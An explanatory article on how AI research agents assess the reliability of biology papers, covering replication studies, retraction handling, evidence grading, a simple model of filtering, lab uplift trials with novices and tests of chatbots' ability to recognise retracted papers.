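# How AI research agents judge source reliability and reconcile conflicting findings in biology

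## Why published biology is hard to rely on

An AI research agent takes a question, plans a search, reads sources and writes a conclusion, over many steps and with little human help. In biology, the sources are mostly journal papers, and many report results that other laboratories cannot reproduce. An agent that finds every relevant paper and accepts all of them as reliable will give bad advice. It also needs to judge how reliable each source is, a skill that doctoral students develop over several years, largely by trying things from the literature that turn out not to work.

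An AI agent that could tell sound methods from flawed ones would save most users months of lab work. It could also help someone who wants to misuse biology but lacks the training to make that judgement. People who assess the risks of AI therefore ask how much uplift it gives, meaning how much better a person does with the AI system than with the tools they already had.

The work divides into retrieval, filtering and reconciliation. Retrieval is finding the documents relevant to a question. Filtering is deciding which of them to trust, rank higher or discard. Reconciliation is reaching a justified conclusion, or justified doubt, from reports that disagree.

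Suppose a laboratory that studies joint repair wants to grow human cartilage cells in a dish and asks an agent for the best published protocol. The agent might retrieve a dozen papers. While filtering them, it notices that a journal has withdrawn one, that another team tested its own protocol on cells from only one donor, and that a third paper omits how densely to seed the cells. Two careful papers remain, but they disagree about oxygen. One team found that low oxygen kept the cells healthy, and the other saw no benefit. The agent may find an explanation, such as one team using fresh cells and the other using cells that had already divided many times. Or the answer may be that nobody knows yet, and that the laboratory should try both conditions on a small scale first.

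### Why a result fails in another laboratory

Chance alone produces many wrong papers. Biologists usually call a difference statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. The share of significant results that are wrong depends on the base rate, here the share of tested ideas that are true, and on statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects a real effect. Power falls as samples shrink. If 100 of 1,000 tested ideas are true, experiments with 80% power detect 80 of them. Another 45 positive results come from the 900 false ideas, 5% of which pass by chance, so 36% of the positive results are wrong. If power is only 20%, which can easily happen with a handful of animals per group, the experiments detect 20 true ideas and the same 45 false ones pass, so 69% are wrong. These numbers are invented,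 and nobody knows the real base rate in most fields, but lower power still raises the share of positive results that are wrong. Small experiments also exaggerate the real effects they detect, because only results that overestimate the effect by chance reach significance.

Selective publication makes this worse. Times Higher Education's *Biomedical scientists struggle to replicate their own findings* describes a survey of about 1,600 published biomedical researchers. Of these, 54% had tried to repeat their own work, and 43% of those who tried had failed. Only 36% of those who tried had published their results. In the same survey, 72% agreed that their field is in a reproducibility crisis, but that figure is less reliable because people who worry about the subject are probably more likely to respond. The publication figure matters more for an agent, which cannot read unpublished experiments.

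Experiments can also mislead when their materials are impure or affect more than the intended target. Researchers once believed that lipopolysaccharide, a molecule from the outer coat of some bacteria, switched on one of the fruit fly's main immune pathways. They had used a commercial preparation that also contained fragments of bacterial cell wall, and when others repeated the work with highly purified components, they found that the fragments were the trigger. Early versions of RNA interference, a technique for silencing a chosen gene, often silenced other genes too, which led researchers to publish claims about the wrong genes.

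A correct measurement can still lead to a wrong conclusion, because cell lines, animal strains and experimental conditions differ. For example, one mutant strain of fly appeared to have lost its appetite, but the normal flies in the comparison probably came from a strain that eats unusually much. A laboratory that repeated the experiment with the same two strains could well get the same result, but it would learn nothing about the gene.

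Fraud also makes published biology less reliable. It ranges from a single doctored image to the output of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts to people who need publications. Many papers also omit details that another laboratory would need to repeat the work, and the extent of this problem became clear only when researchers tried to repeat large numbers of experiments.

### Two attempts to measure the problem

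Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result recurs. This is a harder test than rerunning the original analysis on the original data, which should give the same result every time.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology ran from 2013 to 2020. Its organisers set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published from 2010 to 2012, favouring experiments behind the papers' main conclusions. Fifty of the papers came from the Nature, Cell and Science families of journals. Reviewers had to approve each protocol before work began, and reviewers of the finished studies were told to ignore whether the original result had recurred. The project completed 50 of the 193 experiments, from 23 of the papers.

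*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains what happened to the rest. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to write a protocol from. The team needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers or cell density, for 17 of them, but the gaps were moderate to extreme for 99. Usable data were public for four experiments, and the original authors shared no data for 68%, even on request. They were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and gave no help or did not reply for 32%. The size of the request explained little of this difference. In one case the authors agreed to share a piece of DNA, but after more than a year of legal paperwork the team gave up and rebuilt it.

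Even with approved protocols, 51 of the 76 experiments that the laboratories started needed changes along the way, and the teams could fully make those changes in only 21 of the 51. One group tried repeatedly to get enough tumour cells to carry a marker gene, using new materials and advice from the original authors, but stopped when the costs kept rising. An abandoned experiment like this may raise doubts about the original claim but does not refute it, because, as Errington and colleagues point out, the claim remains untested.

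The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative examined more ordinary work. Its coordinators drew experiments from life-science articles published by Brazilian groups between 1998 and 2017 that used one of three common methods: a colour test for living cells, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that gauges anxiety in rodents. They chose 20 experiments per method and assigned each to three laboratories, for a planned total of 180 replications. Unusually, each laboratory filled gaps in the published method itself, without the original authors' answers. eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the coordinators, explains that the team wanted to know how often someone could succeed from the article alone. An agent that advises from the literature is in a similar position.

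The laboratories carried out 143 replications. A committee that could not see the results excluded 53 of them, mostly for straying from the protocol, using samples that were too small or treating the wrong thing as an independent sample. That left 90 replications of 45 experiments.

| | Cancer Biology project | Brazilian Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments planned | 193 | 60 |
| Experiments in the main results | 50 | 45 |
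| Significant effect in the original direction | 39% | 20% |
| New estimate within the original's 95% confidence interval | 43% | 29% |
| Typical shrinkage of the effect | 85% | 90% |

The percentages for the cancer project cover only experiments whose original result was positive. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the margin of error around an estimate. Most of the original effect disappeared in both projects, but the gap between the two shrinkage figures means little because they use different scales (standardised effects for cancer, relative differences for Brazil).

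The Brazilian team also used less strict criteria. In 44% of the experiments with more than one replication, the original result fell within the range predicted from the new results, and in 42% of all 45 experiments, at least half the laboratories thought they had replicated the result. The interview gives an overall range of 15 to 45%, but the coordinators later found errors in the data they had compiled, corrected 26 replications, and revised the range to 20 to 44%.

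Part of the problem lies in the original papers. Their results were further from the replications than the replications were from one another, which points to something in the published record, such as selective reporting. But the replications also differed considerably among themselves, although the laboratories did not know the original results and had no reason to want a particular answer. Nearly all of them departed from their protocols in some way. Their measurements were also noisier than the originals, which makes a real effect easier to miss. Among experiments with enough statistical power, the success rates were 26 to 38%. The coordinators told eLife that they had expected the problems seen in psychology, namely flexible analysis and publication bias, but found that the technical difficulty of the methods probably mattered too. Another laboratory may therefore be unable to use a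 paper even when it is honest and correct.

Neither project gives a failure rate for biology as a whole. The cancer project chose famous papers with demanding experiments and finished about a quarter of what it planned. The Brazilian laboratories had to fix their methods in advance, whereas a laboratory would normally adjust an experiment until it worked. Fields also differ. Later research has supported most of the claims about fruit fly immunity published before 2011, though supporting a conclusion is a less strict standard than getting the same result from the same experiment. Scientists who predicted the Brazilian outcomes had some success but overestimated how many replications would work.

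### Retracted, unreplicated and contradicted papers

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. Journals generally look for guidance to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) told editors to consider retraction when they had clear evidence that findings were unreliable, whether through misconduct or honest error. Plagiarism, duplicate publication and unethical research were also grounds, so a retracted paper can contain good data. COPE has since added paper mills, authorship that nobody can verify and undisclosed use of AI to the list, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* says that small errors that don't change the conclusions call for a correction instead.

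*Scientific Misconduct*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires retracted papers to stay public with a clear label and a stated reason for the retraction, so searches will still find them.

A failed replication has no such official standing. Somebody repeated the study and did not get the same result, but the original stays in its journal, usually without a notice attached. A contradicted claim may come from a study that nobody has tried to repeat. Another team, often using different methods, reached an incompatible conclusion. Either team could be wrong, or both could be right about the cells or animals they studied.

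Most work that fails is never retracted. In the mid-2010s, journals retracted a little over 400 papers a year while publishing about two million, or roughly one in 5,000. Retractions have risen since, which is partly why COPE rewrote its guidance. They would still have to rise enormously to approach the failure rates in the table, and few scientists would want that, because plenty of competent, honest work turns out to be wrong.

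Journals also handle serious errors inconsistently. Times Higher Education's *Journals fail to take action over ‘fatally flawed’ experiments* covers a study of 31 papers with very similar reagent errors. Journals retracted 14 of them and decided to do nothing about six. Only six responses came within six months, and one retraction took almost three years. The lack of a retraction notice is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound, and popularity is not much better evidence. Treves, Chinn and Krofel (2026) use the term "vampire" articles for papers that people still cite with approval even though others have failed to replicate them or cannot replicate them.

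### How human reviewers weigh evidence

People in medicine have long had to make decisions from unreliable papers, and they use systematic reviews to do it. In a systematic review, a team gathers and weighs all the evidence on one question by a stated method. The reviewers write down the question and the rules for including studies before they begin. They search several databases, usually have two people screen the results independently, assess each study they keep, and combine the findings, pooling them statistically if the studies are similar enough.

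Reviewers judge each study by assessing its risk of bias, the chance that its design or conduct pushed the result away from the truth. For randomised trials, they commonly use a tool from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care. They ask how the researchers assigned people to groups, whether participants received the intended treatment, how much outcome data is missing, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether the researchers picked the reported result from several. Reviewers rate each of these as low risk, some concerns or high risk. They ask similar questions about animal studies, such as whether the person scoring the animals knew which ones had been treated. A result rated high risk may still be correct, but the study's design left room for error.

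Reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the whole body of evidence on one outcome at one of four levels of certainty. High certainty means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means they think the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Low certainty means they have limited confidence in the estimate, and very low certainty means the true effect is probably substantially different from it. Randomised trials traditionally start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies tested other people or treatments than the ones in question), imprecision and suspected publication bias. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when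 an effect is very large.

Suppose six randomised trials test whether a stretching programme eases knee pain. The evidence starts with a rating of high. It drops one level because the patients knew which group they were in and rated their own pain, and another because the trials disagree widely for no obvious reason. The final rating is low. A doctor might still suggest the stretches, since they are cheap and harmless, but would expect the next good trial to change the estimate.

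Laboratory biology does not fit this routine well. There are seldom six studies of the same outcome, and reviewers cannot assess what a paper leaves out. In the cancer project, the original papers reported a statistical analysis for only 78 of the 193 experiments. It is also unclear whether the signs of rigour used in clinical research apply in the laboratory. Among 14 maze experiments in the Brazilian project, effects shrank more on replication when the original experiment had more safeguards such as randomisation and blinding, though the team thought this was probably chance because there were so few experiments.

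## How choosing among sources differs from finding them

An agent can help the cartilage laboratory by finding protocols its staff would have missed, or by identifying which of the protocols they already have are likely to work. The second kind of help is easy to overlook because it leaves the user with fewer papers. Its value depends partly on how people measure uplift.

### Measuring uplift

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, quotes a definition of human uplift studies that gives internet search as an example of the tools people already have. Uplift is measured against those tools, so it depends on them as much as on the AI. An agent that repeats the manual of a common laboratory kit gives almost no uplift to someone who can download the manual.

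Researchers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If 2% of people succeed without an AI system and 5% succeed with it, the uplift is three percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. Both are correct, but the ratio sounds much more impressive.

A claim of uplift also has to specify what improves. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) uses "real uplift" for an improvement in what a person can do at the bench, as opposed to what they know or can plan. Real uplift doesn't translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

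### A simple model of filtering

Suppose a search returns 100 published methods for growing a certain kind of cell, and 20 of them would work in the user's laboratory. A better search returns 200. If the extra methods work at the same rate, 40 of the 200 would work, and a user who picks at random would still need about five attempts on average to find one that does.

Finding more candidates helps when there are so few that possibly none of them is useful. If each method has a 20% chance of working, three methods give a 49% chance that at least one works, and ten give an 89% chance. Search therefore makes it more likely that the candidates include a working method, but the user still has to work out which one it is.

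Now add a filter that keeps 80% of the working methods and 20% of the failing ones. Of the original 100, it keeps 16 that work and 16 that fail, so half of what remains works. The average number of attempts falls from five to two. In general, if a share p of the candidates works, and the filter keeps a share s of the working ones and a share f of the failing ones, the share that works after filtering is

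sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The numerator counts the working methods that survive the filter, and the denominator counts all the methods that survive. The filter's effect is easier to see in odds. Before filtering, the odds that a method works are 1 to 4. The filter multiplies them by s/f, here 0.8/0.2 = 4, which makes them even. An agent that finds something good to say about every paper is close to a more lenient filter that keeps 60% of the failing methods. That filter would multiply the odds by only 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and the user would still need four attempts on average.

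The benefit also depends on the base rate. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2:

| Share that works before filtering | Share that works after | Average attempts before | Average attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 50 | 13 |
| 20% | 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Filtering sources for reliability saves the most work when most of the literature is unreliable, and hardly any for a routine technique with dozens of sound protocols.

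But if only one method works, this filter discards it 20% of the time, and a user who trusts the filter completely will then never find it. Suppose exactly one of ten candidates works. A user who tries them in random order finds it after 5.5 attempts on average. A user who starts with the ones the filter kept, and tries the discarded ones only if those all fail, needs about 2.8. That user takes longer when the filter is wrong but still finds the method that works. So it is usually safer for an agent to rank doubtful methods low than to hide them, at least when the user can keep trying.

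All of this rests on assumptions that real laboratories break:

- Each method either works or fails, whoever tries it. In practice, a method may work only with certain cells or equipment.
- Attempts are independent. Protocols often copy from one another, so if one fails, its relatives probably will too.
- Every attempt costs the same, and the user can tell when one has failed.
- The filter is equally good at catching all failing methods. A fabricated paper that looks careful is harder to catch than a sloppy one.

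The figures for p, s and f are invented. Whether any agent achieves an s of 0.8 and an f of 0.2 would have to be measured, and the result probably differs between tasks such as spotting a retracted paper and predicting which of two protocols, both reported in good faith, will work.

### Is bench skill the real bottleneck?

Many biologists would object that choosing a method is the easy part. A novice with a perfect protocol can still contaminate the cells, misjudge when they are healthy or lose the sample at the last step. Avoiding these mistakes takes tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. If people fail because they lack it, better filtering would change little.

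*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete five tasks in a real laboratory. The materials were chosen for safety, but together the tasks modelled a workflow with potential for misuse. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

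Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in keeping human cells alive, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. This gap was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions (80% against 63%). The AI group as a whole also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked across four of the tasks. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

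So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin by inserting its gene, a standard exercise that takes about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and tests confirmed the protein in three and two cases, respectively. With five people per group, these differences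 could easily be due to chance. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

To some extent, the studies required people to choose between conflicting methods. Hong and colleagues set each task as a goal without a protocol, and participants had to find a method and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The Los Alamos team supplied the materials, but participants pieced together a procedure from papers, suppliers' instructions, blogs or the AI model. Neither team recorded whether participants met contradictory advice or how they resolved it. The techniques were also well established, so most published protocols for them probably work, and the bottom row of the table suggests that a filter would have made little difference. The studies therefore show roughly how AI models of that period affected novices doing standard work, but not how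 good filtering would affect someone facing an unreliable literature.

A later reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), shows that bench skill wasn't the only problem. It examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the bench. But many had requested several wrong components along with the right ones. In their last attempt, only 33 people used the right components, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

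About half of the 60 had already made a choice that ruled out success, often after bad advice from the AI models. No one can know how many of them would have failed at the bench anyway. This choice also differed from deciding which paper to trust, because anyone could work out the answer by examining the supplied DNA sequences closely enough. Still, a wrong choice and poor lab technique look the same from the outside, and the first analysis had mistaken many wrong choices for poor technique. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial's results are already a poor guide to current systems.

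Better filtering helps even where bench skill is the larger problem, because the chance of success is the chance that a method works multiplied by the chance that it is carried out correctly. Suppose a novice carries out a working method correctly 25% of the time. If 20% of the methods work, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the novice needs 20 attempts on average. If a filter raises the share that works to 50%, the chance rises to 12.5% and the average falls to eight. The proportional gain is the same for someone who makes no mistakes, but there is no gain for a novice who can't do the work at all.

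Filtering also gives a novice more reason to practise a protocol again after it fails, which is how people acquire bench skill. After one failed attempt with an unfiltered method, the chance that the method was sound is only 16%, so the novice might reasonably give up on it. With a filtered method, the chance is 43%.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that people learn techniques such as pipetting and sterile work in days with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Judging which of several papers to believe seems closer to the slow end. If so, an agent that can do it replaces a skill that a novice could not learn in a summer. Hong and colleagues' internet group did better than expected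 at growing cells, which fits this picture because the team had thought the task would depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

But Jia and colleagues also argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, for which good instructions are widely available. If they are right, the people of most concern have little need for help filtering sources. Their argument therefore weakens both the case for relying on bench skill as a barrier and the case that filtering is a major source of uplift.

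Laboratory automation could make choosing what to run a larger share of the difficulty of an experiment, because it reduces the practical skill a user needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the instruments. People still prepare the materials and deal with some of the breakdowns, and Turner notes that the work doesn't show that novices could use such a laboratory for anything dangerous.

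### Reviews, colleagues and search rankings

Another objection is that people already have ways to judge sources. Researchers publish systematic reviews, suppliers test their kits, and an experienced colleague can often tell within a minute which protocols won't work. Uplift counts only what the AI adds, so an agent that reaches the same judgments provides no uplift.

This is largely right for much of medicine and for routine techniques. It holds less well for specialised laboratory work, where there may be no review and only a few people have the useful knowledge. Access to experts also matters. Hong and colleagues let the internet group read textbooks, research databases and discussion forums, but not post questions or email anyone. These limits are a fair imitation of working alone, and may also resemble the situation of someone with bad intentions, who has good reason not to explain the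 project to an expert. A doctoral student, by contrast, can usually ask someone nearby.

When people already have a filter, the value of a second one depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Suppose a laboratory's own judgement has raised the share of working methods from 20% to 50%. An agent with the same s and f, and independent errors, would raise it again to 80%. An agent that made exactly the same errors would leave it at 50%. Real agents will fall somewhere in between, because agents and people learn from the same reviews and may favour the same famous journals. An agent might add most by doing checks that people skip because they are boring, such as looking up every reference for a retraction notice.

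Search and filtering are hard to separate in practice. Search engines rank their results, and most users never look past the first page. Agents often rank too. PaperQA2, which answers questions from scientific papers, scores passages for relevance before it writes an answer. If a ranking puts sound papers first, the search has already done some of the filtering.

How much a ranking helps with filtering depends on what it measures. A paper with a fabricated result can match the question perfectly, so ranking by relevance alone may keep working and failing methods at the same rate. In the model, s then equals f and the odds don't change. Citation counts may carry some information about quality, but people go on citing papers that others have failed to replicate. Finding and filtering therefore overlap, though probably only in part, which is a reason to be careful with studies that give people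 a whole AI system and measure only the final result. To isolate filtering, a study has to give everyone the same documents and vary only the help they get in judging them.

One existing study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), comes close to testing this difference, more or less by accident. Novices answered difficult biology questions on a computer, with or without AI models, sometimes for many hours. Those with AI had about four times the odds of answering correctly, and their accuracy was over 17%, compared with roughly 5% for those without it. But on one long task, the researchers gave everyone the key paper, and the advantage disappeared. People without AI averaged 0.58 and people with it averaged 0.53, a difference that was not statistically significant.

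The evidence is too weak to conclude that AI helps with finding papers but not with using them. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. There was also only one paper to read, so nobody had to choose between sources.

Other results from the same study point the other way. AI access raised the share of answers with a major error correction by 37 percentage points (plausible range 6 to 67), but did not significantly change how much independent research people did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting errors may explain the gains better than gathering information does. Catching a mistake is closer to filtering than to search, but these corrections mostly didn't test whether a published source was reliable. However, participants who named finding information as the most useful help outnumbered those who named spotting errors two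 to one.

### Who gains most

Novices have the most to gain in proportion, because they start with almost no ability to filter methods, but trained people can gain more in absolute terms because they more often turn a good choice into a finished experiment. In the model, suppose a novice picks methods at random and carries out a working one correctly 10% of the time. The agent raises the novice's chance of success per attempt from 2% to 5%. A trained biologist carries out a working method correctly 80% of the time and already filters as well as the agent does, but with different errors, so the agent's help raises the biologist's chance from 40% to 64%. The novice's chance grows by a factor of 2.5 and the biologist's by 1.6, but the biologist gains 24 percentage points and the novice gains three.

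Trained people are also better able to notice when the agent is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have the background to recognise a bad answer or to know what to ask next. In their trial, people who used the AI models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues often scored lower than the same kinds of models did alone, which suggests that some of them overruled correct answers or failed to draw them out. A novice choosing between an agent's advice and a blog post still has to judge which source to trust, which is the task the agent was meant to do.

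There is little direct evidence on whether AI helps trained people at the bench. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the leaders of the 153-person trial points out that it directly addressed only whether AI helps novices with laboratory tasks they couldn't otherwise do. Trials with teams of experts would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established protocol. Sources also conflict most when experts do new research, so filtering should matter most there. The existing trials therefore probably provide the least evidence about the people who would find filtering most useful.

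Most of those people do legitimate work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes the medical case for agents that can interpret failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which are a normal part of developing treatments. Suppose a group is deciding which published drug target to pursue, and each one takes six months to test properly. Cutting the average number of attempts from five to two would save a year and a half, along with the animals and money used on dead ends. Wrongly discarding a target could outweigh those savings if it was the only one that would have led to a treatment, so a medical group might accept more false leads to avoid missing a real one.

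The filter works the same way whatever the user intends. A developer can refuse requests about dangerous subjects, but an agent that judges cell culture papers well for a hospital has learned a general skill that would be hard to remove without making the agent worse at medicine.

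## Recognising retracted papers

A retraction should be the easiest sign of unreliability for an agent to catch, because a journal has already examined the paper, withdrawn it and published a notice. The agent only has to find out that the notice exists, which it might do in four ways. The model may have information about the retraction from its training data. The word "RETRACTED" may appear in the title. A publisher or database may flag the retraction in the paper's metadata, the structured record of its title, authors, date and status. Or the agent can run a live check by looking the paper up in a current list of retractions while it works on the answer.

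Lists of retracted papers are public and free. Retraction Watch keeps a database of retractions, and Crossref, an organisation that registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for journal papers, distributes it. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, puts a red warning at the top of a retracted paper's record. Coverage of older retractions is good. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 400 retracted papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Journals had retracted all of them at least two years earlier, so the catalogue had had time to update its records. It contained 397 of the papers and flagged 392 as retracted.

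### What models remember

Language models often learn from retracted papers without learning about the retractions. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used for training, and estimated that it contained about 12,200 retracted papers. Of the retracted health and biology papers in the search, 48% were in the collection. For 79% of a sample of 145 retracted papers from the collection, nothing in it mentioned the retraction. Models also train on news stories and web pages, which may report a retraction, but no model's training data covers retractions that happened after the data ended.

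In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three large language models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each paper had been retracted. The models ran offline and could not search, so they could use only the text provided and what they had learned in training. The choice of papers favoured the models, because every paper had attracted a lot of attention on social media and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

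OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 papers (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 recognised 19 (12%). All three models recognised the same 14 papers, too many to be lucky guesses, since independent guessing at those rates would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average. All three missed the same 125. When they answered no, their explanations often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the abstract, which suggests that they had scanned the text for a label rather than recalled anything about the paper.

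Even when the models correctly recognised a paper as retracted, they usually got the details wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, but the journal's notice concerned inaccurate descriptions of the materials, measurements and data processing, and doubts about the electrical data. The models also often named the wrong journal. An agent that relied on memory therefore could not tell whether a retraction affected the finding it was about to use.

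False alarms were rare. Thelwall asked the models the same question about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. Given the full text, the models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times and correctly reported no retraction 48,977 times. Given only titles and abstracts, they were wrong 28 times and correct 48,803 times. Nearly half the responses in the full-text test contained no usable answer, so the true error rate is somewhat uncertain. Some false alarms included a complete, invented retraction notice. The false alarms probably did not reflect real flaws in the papers, because the same models reported clear errors in most published articles in a follow-up test.

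But retractions are also rare. The title-and-abstract test implies that the models wrongly flagged about six in every 10,000 valid papers as retracted. Suppose 100 papers in a collection of 100,000 have been retracted. Models with Thelwall's average results would correctly flag about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 57 valid papers, so most of their warnings would be wrong. If a model flags a paper from memory, the agent should look up the retraction before discarding the paper.

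Models may also fail to mention a retraction unless someone asks. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes an earlier study in which Thelwall's team asked ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 retracted or seriously questioned papers, 30 times each. They didn't ask about retraction, because an ordinary user wouldn't. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a serious concern, and ChatGPT rated most of the papers highly.

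A model can also look careful because it fails to find the paper. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025) compared three chatbots' answers to one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek only one. But ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying which paper a question came from, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers because it failed to find them, not because it filtered them out.

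### Tests of tools that can search

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of literature tools. Between June and September 2025, the team tested nine freely available tools on 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical. Ten were the most cited retracted papers on Retraction Watch's list, and five were very recent retractions. For each paper, the team asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper itself, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. They removed any retraction label from the title, asked each question twice, and marked vague answers such as "controversial" as wrong.

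| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers that appeared in overviews without a warning | Repeated answers that changed the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11% |
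| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 9% |
| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 25% |

The bottom three are sold specifically for research, and none of them handled a single paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on stored databases that are updated too rarely, but could not establish the cause. The test covered only 15 papers, so the differences among the general chatbots mean little. The overview column is also hard to interpret, since a tool may leave out a retracted paper because it filtered the paper out, failed to find it or selected another article.

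The team never asked whether a valid paper had been retracted, so a tool that always answered yes would have scored well on that question. Metze and colleagues avoided this problem in a study covered by Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, 50 were papers of his that still stood, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt, so a chatbot could not succeed just by recognising his name. The chatbots were unreliable and gave different results when Metze's team repeated the prompt.

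Journalists found similar problems in tools that search the literature. An MIT Technology Review article from September 2025, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports a test with 21 retracted papers. Consensus used 18 of them in its answers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without warning that the papers had been retracted. Consensus has since added retraction data.

All these tests involved tools from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a systematic test of the searching agents of late 2026. The most recent evidence is two anecdotes from McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*. They asked ChatGPT for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a protein on immune cells, regulates the immune response. It recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", although the journal had retracted that paper in July 2024 for falsified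 data. It also recommended a study of soy labels and taste that had been retracted in 2017. McIntosh and Agrawal don't say which version of ChatGPT they used or whether it searched the web. Two failures are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that newer chatbots can still miss retractions that are years old.

Checking whether a paper has been retracted is simple, and tools could already do it in 2025, so better reasoning alone won't necessarily make agents better at recognising retracted papers. It matters more whether an agent runs the check without being told to and whether its answer reflects the result.

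### Where the warning gets lost

Small tests by Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, show that whether a tool recognises a retraction depends heavily on where it gets its information. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* compares a famous retracted paper on scientific mentorship with one that a journal had withdrawn quietly. Ai2 ScholarQA warned about the famous paper but missed the quiet one, probably because it relied on what other articles said about them. Undermind, another literature tool, caught the quiet paper but missed the famous one; only its record for the quiet paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. The research modes of OpenAI and Gemini, which search the whole web, found both retraction notices.

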